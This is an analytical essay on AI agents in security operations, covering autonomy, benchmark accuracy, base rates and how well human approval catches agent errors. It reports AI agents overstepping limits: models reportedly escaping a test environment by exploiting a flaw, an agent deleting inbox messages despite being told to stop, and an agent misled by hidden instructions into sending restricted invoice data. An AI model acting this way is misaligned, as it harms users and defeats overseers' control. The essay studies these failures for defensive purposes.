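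The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) keeps the human defender accountable but allows autonomous actions that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". The Directorate also expects AI to run several playbooks in parallel at machine speed, with people overseeing the high-impact decisions.

The Directorate also wants a person to approve "state-changing actions", but this rule is unclear because nearly every containment action changes the state of something. Isolating a laptop does, for example, yet it can also be narrow, preapproved and reversible. The two rules are compatible if approval in advance counts as approval, and a customer who reads them this way ends up close to the middle position. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took a similar position in July, when it called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and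 advised starting with lower-risk uses, then extending autonomy as confidence grows.

### Mellen's objection to the autonomous SOC

Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research company Forrester, rejected autonomous defence altogether in 2022. She explained why in Forrester's *The “Autonomous SOC” Is A Pipe Dream*, and Comeau (2022) reported her view in *Is an Autonomous SOC Possible?*

Mellen's first reason was that automation suits simple, repeatable processes, while a SOC constantly faces new attacks, technology and people. Even a simple process can go wrong. Software that closes departing employees' accounts might lock out the chief executive if nobody checks who has left. Each step a team adds to a playbook also narrows the range of cases it fits. She wrote that security teams struggle to get much value from more than five to ten playbooks, and that most of those only add information to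 alerts.

Mellen's second reason was that attackers look for ways around the rules that a security tool follows, or attack the tool itself. By contrast, a computer could beat the world chess champion because both players kept to the same rules. She concluded that the autonomous SOC would "never be a reality", because technology is not capable of human ingenuity.

Her criticism of playbooks was sound, and vendors now use much the same argument to sell agents. Her claim about ingenuity has become much less convincing. According to the Directorate's July statement, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face first escaped their test environment, partly by finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Software that can invent such an attack can presumably also look for one. Mellen's point that attackers adapt to the defence, and may target it directly, still holds because it does not depend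 on the limits of older software.

Mellen has welcomed AI for some of the work. In a later interview, Tines' *Is the future of the SOC autonomous?*, she said report writing is one of the main ways generative AI helps analysts, who can spend an hour or more on a report after an incident. Forrester's current advice on AI agents in general is also less absolute than her 2022 article. Its *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, which promotes the company's own controls, requires human approval for actions with irreversible effects.

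A more recent objection is that agents are hard to rely on because their results may not be repeatable. In 2022, Mellen worried about inconsistent inputs, but the Five Eyes agencies warn that an agent may take different actions even when two prompts appear identical, partly because models have a random element.

Suppose a SOC replays the 02:00 finance login 20 times, and the agent proposes disabling the account in 17 runs but closes the alert in three. If the agent closed the alert during a real attack, the person answerable for it would struggle to explain that to the board. A customer can run this test with little effort before giving an agent any authority. It would be fair to give several analysts the same alert too, because they may also disagree.

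### Autonomy in research systems

Shahriar and colleagues offer some evidence on how designers treat attack and defence. They compared 47 attack-only systems with 35 defence-only systems, drawn from 274 papers on AI agents and security. They used another scale of autonomy, numbered zero to three.

| Level | What the system may do | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recommend only | 0 | 5 |
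| 1 | Assist a human operator | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | Do parts of the work alone, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | Do the whole task with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

The researchers count 86% of the defensive systems and 17% of the offensive ones as keeping some form of human approval. They inferred these figures from the systems' autonomy levels and did not check each system for an approval step. They counted every system below level 3 as having one, including five defensive systems that only make recommendations and so have no action to approve. The ten defensive systems at level 2 are the clearest cases of software that acts but must stop for permission.

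The difference is still large, and the researchers give two explanations that don't quite agree. They first call human approval in defensive systems a deliberate trade-off and say it does not reflect a gap in capability. Later they write that the difference in autonomy reflects both capability and acceptable risk. Their survey gives some support to the second explanation, since it includes a benchmark in which leading models, when given no hints, failed badly at finding malicious events in raw Windows logs.

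The setting probably matters too. Many of the offensive agents run in sandboxes, closed test environments where a mistake harms nobody, so researchers have little reason to add an approval step. Designers of defensive tools that might work on a company's real network have a much better reason to be careful. This fits the second step of Chismon's argument, because designers grant more autonomy where failure does little harm.

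The survey's counts show how people build these systems, but not whether that caution is prudent or a handicap. A researcher could find out by running the same attacks against a defensive agent with and without an approval step, then comparing how much damage intruders and mistaken actions cause in each case. Requiring approval seems prudent for actions such as shutting down a server, but it would be a handicap if it applied to every quarantined email.

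### The cost of waiting

Supporters of autonomy reply that waiting for approval is also a choice, and that it gives the intruder time to act. Salesforce's *Spy vs. Spy at Machine Speed* makes this argument using a ransomware attack that the security company Sysdig named Jade Puffer. A person started the operation, but an AI agent carried out the whole technical intrusion, from exploring the target to encrypting and deleting a database. Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, says such intrusions happen in milliseconds, "far too fast for human intervention".

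Even CrowdStrike's fastest breakout took 27 seconds, so it is an exaggeration to say that a whole intrusion takes milliseconds. Fast attacks are also older than AI agents. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) gives the example of the WannaCry ransomware, which spread between networks by itself and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers, but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand of them because of a kill switch. Human approval was always too slow for an attack like WannaCry, so speed alone doesn't show that AI has suddenly made approval unworkable.

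The argument for autonomous action is stronger when it doesn't depend on millisecond response times, and some of the NCSC's statements support it. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a November announcement, warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. In December the NCSC added that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC's Cyber Shield plan also allows for defence without human intervention. If attacks become more frequent and more damaging, each hour of waiting does more harm, even if the risk of a mistaken action stays the same.

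Chismon acknowledges this drawback. He warns organisations against simply waiting for autonomous defence and tells them to keep improving their security in the traditional way. That advice should reduce intrusions, but it doesn't help a manager decide what to do about an intruder who is already inside.

Requiring approval can also give that manager a poor incentive. In the earlier laptop example, a mistaken isolation costs $2,000 and a correct one prevents a loss of $200,000. If the chance of a real attack is 10%, the expected cost is $1,800 for isolating the laptop and $20,000 for leaving it online. Isolation is the better choice for the company, but nine times out of ten the manager will have cut off an innocent colleague. A manager who gets blamed for those nine cases, while everyone blames the attacker for the loss in the tenth, may start refusing to approve isolations.

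If a person must answer for each action, someone should also answer for each delay and refusal. The SOC could record when each request arrived, who responded and what happened in between. It could also decide in advance what the agent does when nobody responds. The agent might isolate an ordinary laptop after five minutes without an answer, but for the order server it might keep calling people until someone responds. The person who set those defaults would answer for a laptop isolated by mistake, and for whatever an intruder did on the server while the agent waited.

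## How often the agents are right

Published results on how often agents are correct range from under 4% to over 97%, mainly because the agents were tested on different tasks. Agents do well at judging alerts that another tool has raised, and far worse at finding an intruder in raw logs with no alert to start from.

### Judging an alert

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built at their own company, Amazon Web Services. They replayed 129 patterns from real incidents, with variations, in controlled cloud accounts to produce 794 cases. Of these, 475 were attacks and 319 were harmless events suspicious enough to raise an alert. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases, so it missed 14 attacks and raised 85 false alarms.

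According to Begimher and colleagues, second-tier analysts typically recognise 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false positives. Those ranges come from SOC records, and no analyst reviewed the same 794 cases as the agent, so the comparison is weak evidence that the agent outperforms an analyst.

The agent did worst on alerts about malicious files, where it dismissed only 47.8% of the harmless cases. It could read the log of actions in the cloud account, but that log does not show what programs do inside a machine. The results for the four types of attack imply an overall dismissal rate of about 69%, so the reported figure of 73.4% may be slightly too high.

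General-purpose models can score well on triage too. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 judged 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one set and 34 of 35 in another. But the second set contained only five real attacks, and GPT-5 missed one of them. Software that called every alert harmless would have scored 86% on that set.

#### Why agents dismiss real attacks

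How an agent organises its work can matter as much as the model it uses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on the same 1,247 alerts, using the same model (GPT-4.1, from 2025) and log store. An attack had caused 225 of the alerts, and even the best design dismissed 40.4% of those.

The researchers read the agents' search histories and found three causes:

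- Agents treated an empty search as evidence of innocence. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, against 30.3% when at least one search returned records. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing.
- Agents that reviewed their own work usually made it worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts and spoiled 79 right ones.
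- Agents did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before passing it to an analyst, although nobody may look at a closed alert again.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system to avoid these mistakes. One agent gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. Another challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides between them or orders another round of searches. The third agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same model, this system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

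The improvement is large, but the test may have been easy for a system that examined the right data. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line instruction to escalate every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false positives, a slightly better result than the new system's. The study is therefore more useful for explaining why agents fail than for predicting how often the redesigned system would fail on another network.

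### Searching without an alert

In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave each model a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked it to find the exact times of the malicious events. The models could search freely but had no alert or hints about what to look for. The records came from 105 real attack procedures, which the researchers combined into 26 campaigns.

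The best of the five models, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every attack tactic, such as stealing credentials or moving between machines. Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for five of 13 tactics, and the other four models didn't reach it for any.

Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* explains why it is hard to find malicious events without an alert. The searcher does not know how many there are, ordinary administration can look like an intruder exploring the network, and a clue may make sense only alongside another clue 40,000 records later. An agent with an alert already knows which machine, account and time to start from.

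The 3.8% figure makes the models look worse than they would be in practice, because a SOC does not need to find every malicious event. Finding one stolen login can lead an analyst to the rest of the intrusion. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* gives a figure of 46% for the same model, which appears to measure the share of attack tactics it noticed. But every model missed whole categories of attack, leaving an analyst with no findings to follow up in those categories.

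Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, argues that models need extra software around them to do this work. It sells such software in the form of AI agents for SOCs, but the results of Tsegai and colleagues suggest that the argument has some merit.

#### Investigating a server after a break-in

In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a task between these two extremes. They attacked ten cloud servers and gave each of 23 models a read-only copy of the disk, together with the alerts and scan results from a security product. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions had raised an alert, so the agent had to find the rest by searching the disk. It then wrote reports on what had happened and a plan for repairing the server, but did not carry out any repairs.

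Security experts drew up 280 checkpoints, and three AI models graded the reports against them. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for repair plans. No model both detected everything and planned a complete repair on any server. Opus 4.7 was also one of the three graders, and its average leaves out a server that it refused to investigate on safety grounds.

All 23 models were better at finding problems than at planning repairs. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% for detection but 36.0% for planning. A typical plan stopped a malicious program and deleted its file, but did not replace the passwords the intruder had stolen. In the 02:00 case, an agent like this might propose isolating the finance laptop but not securing the account.

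The agents still found far more than the conventional scanner that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. The scanner scored 2.1% for finding the methods an intruder uses to keep access after a restart, and Opus 4.7 scored 67.8%. An agent that misses a third of these methods is a poor replacement for a skilled investigator, but it could greatly help a team that has only the scanner.

| Test | What the agent starts with | What it must do | Best result |
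|---|---|---|---|
| SIR-Bench | An alert | Decide whether it is an attack | 97.1% of attacks recognised, 73.4% of harmless cases dismissed |
| Tsegai and colleagues | An alert and a searchable log store | Close the alert or pass it on | 96.9% of attack alerts passed on |
| SecRespond | Alerts for about a third of the attacker's actions | Find everything and plan repairs | 79.0% for detection, 65.7% for planning |
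| Cyber Defense Benchmark | Raw logs | Find every malicious event | 3.8% of events found |

### Newer models

Some of these figures are probably out of date. Wang and colleagues found that detection scores rose from 69.5% to 79.0% over three releases of Claude Opus, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than Gemini 3 Flash. None of the four tests in the table included GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the models that broke into AISI's simulated network. The 3.8% figure seems the most likely to have changed, since it comes from models available in April 2026. MSSP Alert reports that Simbian later tested Opus 4.7, which also failed.

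*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested some later models on an easier task. The models answered 31 questions about two recorded intrusions, and for most questions they also received the answers to earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%.

The intrusions and the answers to the questions about them have been public for years, so the researchers also tested the models without the logs. Opus 4.8 still scored 50.0%, which suggests it had learned some answers in training. Fable 5 scored only 14.6%. Its 88.4% with the logs is therefore better evidence of real investigation than Opus 4.8's higher score.

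The same model can also score differently at different times. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.4% in one set of runs and 78.8% in a later one. OpenAI had changed the status of the researchers' account in between, but Kassianik and colleagues could not tell whether this, the date or a change at the provider caused the drop. The accuracy of a product that relies on an outside model could therefore change even if the customer changes nothing.

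### Choosing what to contain

An agent that reaches the correct verdict may still take the wrong action. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each. In every incident, an intruder advanced from a phishing email towards stealing data, while the agent investigated and could isolate machines, block web domains or reset users.

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against harmless targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at least one wrong containment action in 45% of incidents, and GPT-5.2 did so in 82.5%. Across the four models, about three in ten actions were wrong. The agents checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38–54% of their actions.

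This test is the most relevant one for a customer considering autonomous containment, because it measures what agents do. It is also harsh, because every incident included text planted to mislead the agent and the instructions listed every containment tool. All four models now have successors. Every incident contained a real attack, so the test doesn't show how often the models would act when nothing was wrong.

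Before language models, researchers mostly built autonomous defenders with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a score. In the CAGE challenges, public competitions that began in 2021, these defenders protected simulated networks in CybORG. They chose from a short list of moves, such as checking or restoring a machine, and the simulator scored each move immediately. A SOC gets no such score, and someone has to interpret the emails, alerts and logs it receives as evidence.

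Later systems such as SENTINEL-RL combine reinforcement learning with language models. Barnes trained a small language model on the simulated incidents with reinforcement learning, but the trained model still took a wrong action in 70% of them.

### How far to trust an "attack" verdict

Even an agent that recognises 97.1% of attacks can be wrong most of the time when it reports one. The reason is the base rate, the share of alerts that are real attacks. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of real attacks that the agent recognises and *f* the share of harmless alerts that it wrongly calls attacks, then

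share of "attack" verdicts that are correct = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For the agent in SIR-Bench, *d* is 0.971 and *f* is 1 − 0.734 = 0.266. The table applies these rates to a SOC with 500 alerts a day.

| Base rate | Real attacks flagged | Harmless alerts flagged | "Attack" verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 of 5 on most days | 132 of 495 | 3.6% |
| 10% | 49 of 50 | 120 of 450 | 29% |
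| 60% (roughly the mix in SIR-Bench) | 291 of 300 | 53 of 200 | 85% |

The agent is equally skilled in every row. At a base rate of 1%, harmless alerts outnumber attacks by 99 to 1, so a modest error rate on harmless alerts produces far more false alarms than there are attacks. The agent would have to dismiss about 99.9% of harmless alerts for 90% of its "attack" verdicts to be correct.

These numbers are only illustrative, because Begimher and colleagues chose and built their test cases. The agent might do better on the routine false alarms that fill a real queue, or worse on an unfamiliar network. People face the same problem. At a base rate of 1%, an analyst in the middle of the researchers' ranges would be right about 3.4% of the time.

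The same agent would be much more reliable when it closes alerts. At a base rate of 1%, only about one in 2,500 of the alerts it closes would be a real attack. The SOC would still miss roughly one attack a week, but its analysts would have 137 alerts a day to read instead of 500. At these rates, the agent would be useful for sorting alerts but unfit to shut down a server on its own. Isolating a laptop could still be worthwhile even if only 3.6% of the alerts it flags are real attacks, because the threshold for that action is so low when the only alternative is to do nothing.

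#### Combining signals

Products can raise the share of correct verdicts by waiting for several signals to agree. The SIR-Bench agent labels 97.1% of real attacks and 26.6% of harmless events as attacks, so each independent signal of this strength multiplies the odds of an attack by 3.65. If 1% of events are attacks, the probability of an attack rises to 12% after two such signals, 33% after three and 87% after five.

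A product that waits for all five signals before acting would miss 14% of attacks. In the rest, the intruder could carry on until the fifth signal appeared.

One rare signal can be more useful than several common ones. Suppose a method of stealing credentials appears in half of all attacks but in only 1 in 1,000 harmless alerts. Seeing it multiplies the odds of an attack by 500, which raises the probability from 1% to 83%. A product that acted only on this signal would usually be right to act, but it would miss half of all attacks.

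Microsoft's attack disruption also relies on combined signals. Combining them improves accuracy less when the signals share a cause, for example when one faulty update produces unusual logins, strange programs and new network connections on the same laptop.

### Repeatability

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) ran one attack case and one harmless case 100 times each with four fairly small models to measure how much verdicts vary on the same evidence.

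| Model | Attack case: malicious / harmless / uncertain | Harmless case: malicious / harmless / uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 / 0 / 6 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 52 / 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 / 3 / 2 | 1 / 85 / 14 |

Outright reversals were rare, and most of the variation was between a clear verdict and "uncertain". This variation is fairly safe for a SOC that sends uncertain cases to an analyst. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer every time, but it always called the harmless case "uncertain", so an analyst would still have had to review it. The experiment used only two cases, so it can't show how these models would behave on borderline alerts, where a verdict is most likely to change.

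Other security tools show more variation. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) cites a scanner for malicious AI agent add-ons that changed its verdict on 14% of the add-ons over five runs. The scanner's model was at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness, but small numerical differences can remain, partly because the provider's computers process requests in changing batches. In *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), most queries gave identical results in five runs, but about 5% switched between completely right and completely wrong.

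Average scores can hide inconsistency between runs. The SIR-Bench results varied by only one to three percentage points over ten runs, but an agent could miss 14 attacks in every run, and different ones each time. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) therefore recommends that testers also report the worst result, the variance and how often a critical failure occurs.

Tsegai and colleagues tested an agent design that ran three investigations and followed the majority. It missed 54.2% of the attack alerts, because a majority vote keeps any mistake that most of the runs make. A SOC could call an analyst when the runs disagree, though it would have to pay for every run.

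### Calibration

The rules for when an agent should act depend on its probabilities being calibrated, and few of these studies measured calibration. Eilertsen and colleagues' workflow produces a confidence score between 0 and 1, but the score only guides the model's own decision. Barnes uses "calibration" to mean whether a model holds back from acting without enough evidence, which a model could do while still stating the wrong probabilities.

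A customer can check an agent's calibration with past cases, but the cases need to come from the customer's own queue because calibration depends on the base rate. An agent tuned on a test in which 60% of cases were attacks might reasonably give an "attack" verdict a probability of 85%. In a SOC where 1% of alerts are attacks, the probability for the same verdict should be about 4%.

### Vendors' accuracy claims

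Vendors' figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. Microsoft's claim of at least 99% for containment already reflects the base rate among its customers, which matters because base rates affect this kind of figure most. However, Microsoft counts the correct detections itself, and a detector can reach 99% by flagging only the most obvious cases.

Simbian told SecurityBrief that it had reached "95% accuracy in production enterprise environments". Without a definition of accuracy, a customer can learn little from that number. If 1% of alerts are attacks, software that dismisses every alert is 99% accurate and catches no attacks. A useful claim would include the share of attacks caught, the share of harmless alerts dismissed, the base rate of attacks, and who decided which alerts were real.

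Independent tests of finished products seem scarce. Most of the studies here tested general-purpose models in the researchers' own software, and SIR-Bench tested an agent from the company that wrote the benchmark. *SastBench* (2026), a public test for AI that sorts the findings of code scanners, describes companies' reports on their own closed products as "hard to validate". For now, a customer's best evidence probably comes from running a product alongside its own analysts for several weeks and comparing their verdicts. This comparison won't reveal attacks that both missed unless the customer stages some itself.

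### What practitioners report

In July 2026, SANS published a survey of 536 security and IT practitioners whose organisations use AI or plan to. The full report, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), says that 63% saw significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. They complained most about false positives, trouble recognising new threats, and confident but wrong output. The share using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78% over the same period, so the rise in reported shortcomings may come more from wider use than from worse products.

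About two-thirds of respondents said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times. These counts don't give an error rate, because they don't include the number of investigations. Twenty mistakes would be a much worse record over 100 investigations than over 100,000. Fourteen companies sponsored the survey, including Microsoft and Google, and Bromiley works for a security company. None of them had an obvious reason to exaggerate the failures.

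Many teams could not work out their AI's error rates. Only 25% track the share of real threats their AI catches, and 17% formally track its rate of false positives, although 41% cite fewer false positives as a measure of success. The most common measure is time and cost savings, on which an agent that wrongly closes alerts would score well.

The survey also asked which decisions respondents would trust AI to make without a person. Threat classification came first at 49%, while 37% chose incident response and only 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. Some practitioners therefore appear more willing to let AI respond to an attack than decide whether there is one, even though responding to a false alarm is a mistake however well the agent does it.

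## Whether human approval catches mistakes

Agents sometimes propose the wrong action. Human approval protects against this if the approver notices and rejects wrong proposals without rejecting too many right ones. An approver who accepts every proposal delays the action and records a sign-off but catches no mistakes.

Approvers miss mistakes partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when the available evidence contradicts it. An analyst who reads "harmless, employee working late" beside the 02:00 login may not check whether anyone unlocked the laptop's screen. Alert fatigue is another cause. People who see hundreds of alerts a day, nearly all of them false, give each one less attention and start to answer from habit.

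People can also lose the skill they need to disagree. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes this argument about operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which is often the hardest part. Operators must take over when the automation fails, but they have had little practice because it does the routine work. Bainbridge also noted that even a motivated person cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where little happens. A SOC analyst who mostly approves an agent's proposals is in a similar position.

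### A trial with professional analysts

There is little evidence on how analysts respond to AI advice. According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), few experiments have tested how a tool's confidence signals affect analysts' decisions. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025).

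In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged whether 25 emails were malicious. One group of 52 worked without AI. A second group of 56 saw the verdict and reasoning of Microsoft's phishing agent, and a note on how often the agent was right. A third group of 59 received the emails in the agent's order of priority but did not know an agent was involved. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so the researchers planted two in each analyst's queue: a malicious email with a "harmless" verdict and a harmless email with a "malicious" one.

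The table compares the first two groups by how many of the analysts' judgements matched the agent's verdict, whether or not the analysts could see it.

| Agent's verdict | Matched by analysts without AI | Matched by analysts who saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious, wrong | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless, correct | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, wrong | 17% | 46% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. Some of that gap may come from the order of the emails. Analysts who saw the verdicts came across the wrongly cleared email in a long run of harmless ones, while the group without AI saw emails in random order. The third group could separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the order, but Bono gives no figures for that group on these emails.

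"Malicious" verdicts matter more for containment because they lead an agent to propose an action. For these verdicts, the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance, and Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp them. But each analyst saw only one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. Analysts also accepted more than half of these wrong verdicts, so their review was a poor safeguard whether or not the agent influenced them.

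Approval can also stop correct actions. Suppose an agent proposes 100 containment actions and 80 are justified, which is the accuracy simulated in the trial. At the rates in the table, analysts would reject about nine of the 20 mistaken actions and about ten of the 80 justified ones. Approval would be worthwhile only if taking a mistaken action did more harm than rejecting a justified one.

The result changes when most of the agent's "attack" verdicts are wrong. In the earlier example of a SOC with 500 alerts a day, the agent flagged five real attacks and 132 harmless alerts. If analysts judged those alerts as they judged the emails, they would prevent 61 mistaken actions a day and block 0.6 correct ones on average. At the laptop costs used earlier, approval would save about $121,000 a day and lose about $120,000, so it barely breaks even before counting the analysts' time. For the order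 server, where a needless shutdown costs half as much as a correct one saves, approval would clearly save money.

Bono concludes instead that analysts should not review the emails the agent clears, because they will probably agree with it anyway. Microsoft sells the agent, and the product already works this way. Alternatively, a SOC could hide the verdict from analysts who check cleared emails. If five of 100 cleared emails were malicious, analysts who saw the verdict would catch about three and raise 13 false alarms, while those who didn't see it would catch about four and raise 33. Hiding the verdict therefore improves the check but creates more work, so a SOC could probably do it only for a sample of cleared emails.

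### Analysts in a working SOC

Analysts do overrule an AI system in ordinary work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant built by two researchers who worked as analysts in a university SOC for 14 months. The assistant could search records and draft reports but could not change anything on the network. Six experienced analysts then used it on 108 alerts.

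The analysts reused some or all of the assistant's text in 91% of their final reports but kept its verdict in only 67%. In 34 cases they deleted its recommended action, though they usually kept most of the investigation. Many of these corrections relied on local knowledge. For example, the assistant repeatedly gave uncertain assessments of a kind of connection that makes a private device reachable from the internet. Analysts closed 15 such alerts as harmless because students at the university often set up these connections.

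In all seven outright reversals, analysts changed the verdict from malicious to harmless, and no analyst added an action that the assistant had not recommended. The assistant may have been too cautious. But the trial suggests that people are worse at catching an attack the assistant has dismissed. Banstola and colleagues did not have the alerts independently re-investigated, so nobody knows how many attacks both the assistant and the analysts missed.

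Analysts were much more willing to use the assistant once they could check its evidence quickly. They used it on only three alerts in the first four weeks, and one analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of the page behind each lookup, which the text-only model could not have invented. Analysts used it on 105 alerts over the next nine weeks. A screenshot shows what a search returned, but not whether the agent should have searched for something else, so an agent that treats an empty search as evidence that nothing is wrong could still attach a genuine screenshot of it.

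### What the approval request shows

The clearest measurements of what helps an approver come from office work rather than security. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or refused actions by an AI agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

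In one case, the user told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note led the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, which it then requested approval to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name looked normal, so an approver had to know where the contents came from to see the problem.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
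|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out the effect seemed to help further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

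Security analysts might do better, but they can face the same problem. A request to block the bank's address might look routine to an approver who doesn't know that the agent has already disabled one payroll clerk's account and isolated the other clerk's laptop. The approver would need to see in the request that the three actions together stop the payroll.

### How much people can review

Reviewing 500 verdicts a day at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, more than five analysts can do in eight-hour shifts without a break. Two analysts would have less than two minutes for each verdict, even if they did nothing else.

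Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to show how too much review could make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews, then tires, losing two percentage points of accuracy with each further review until accuracy reaches 20%. When this reviewer checked all 125 of a coding agent's actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when software sent only 64% of the actions for review. The result follows from the assumed decline in accuracy, and nobody has measured whether real reviewers tire at that rate. An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer by hiding a dangerous request among many harmless ones.

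A SOC that can't review everything carefully has to choose what to review. The table is based on five minutes per review and ten proposed actions a day that could cause serious harm, such as shutting down a server.

| What people review | Time per day | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 verdicts | 41 hours 40 minutes | Mistakes that tired or hurried reviewers accept |
| A random tenth of verdicts | 4 hours 10 minutes | Most one-off mistakes |
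| Ten consequential actions | 50 minutes | Attacks the agent dismisses, and small actions that add up |

Sampling works well for mistakes that recur but badly for rare ones. If the agent wrongly closed 20 similar alerts a day, a random tenth would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them on the first day. The agent in the earlier example missed about one attack a week, so a random tenth would include a missed attack about every ten weeks, and the reviewer might still not recognise it. Sampling also usually finds a mistake after the agent has acted.

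Reviewing only consequential actions leaves much more time for each. A SOC could spend 25 minutes on each of the ten actions and still use only a tenth of the time that full review takes, provided the attack allows a wait that long. Also reviewing a random tenth of the verdicts would bring the total to a little over eight hours a day, and the sample would include some of the alerts that the agent had closed.

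### What an approver needs

An approver needs enough time to examine the evidence. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the full log took more than twice as long as people with a short description. A SOC that gives its manager 20 seconds per request, or rewards analysts for the number of alerts they close, should expect them to agree with the agent. The Microsoft trial paid analysts partly for speed, which may have made them more likely to accept the agent's verdicts.

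Approvers also need evidence from sources other than the agent. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. For the finance login, the approver could look at the sign-in records before opening the agent's explanation, or phone the employee. These checks would take too long for every alert, but seem reasonable before disabling the account of someone who releases payments.

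The approver must know enough to disagree with the agent, and seniority doesn't guarantee that. In the Microsoft trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8–9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did. Bono suggests that junior analysts spend more of their working time on reported phishing. If practice explains the difference, the result supports Bainbridge's concern, because analysts lose that practice when an agent takes over routine triage. At the Black Hat security conference in August, security executive Katie Moussouris warned companies against replacing all their interns and entry-level staff with AI, according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026). A SOC could have people investigate a share of its alerts without AI, which would maintain their skills and provide independent verdicts to compare with the agent's.

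Finally, the approver must be able to stop the action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. As with permissions, the software has to enforce a refusal. In a poll by the professional association ISACA, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident (ISACA, *RSA 2026 The Agent Revolution Is Already Here*, 2026).

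A SOC can test whether its approvers meet these conditions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output, counting how many the approvers catch, and tracking whether they disagree with the agent less often over time. Less disagreement could mean that the agent has improved or that approvers have stopped checking, and planted errors would help distinguish the two. The SOC should also plant proposals known to be correct, because an approver who rejects everything would catch every error.

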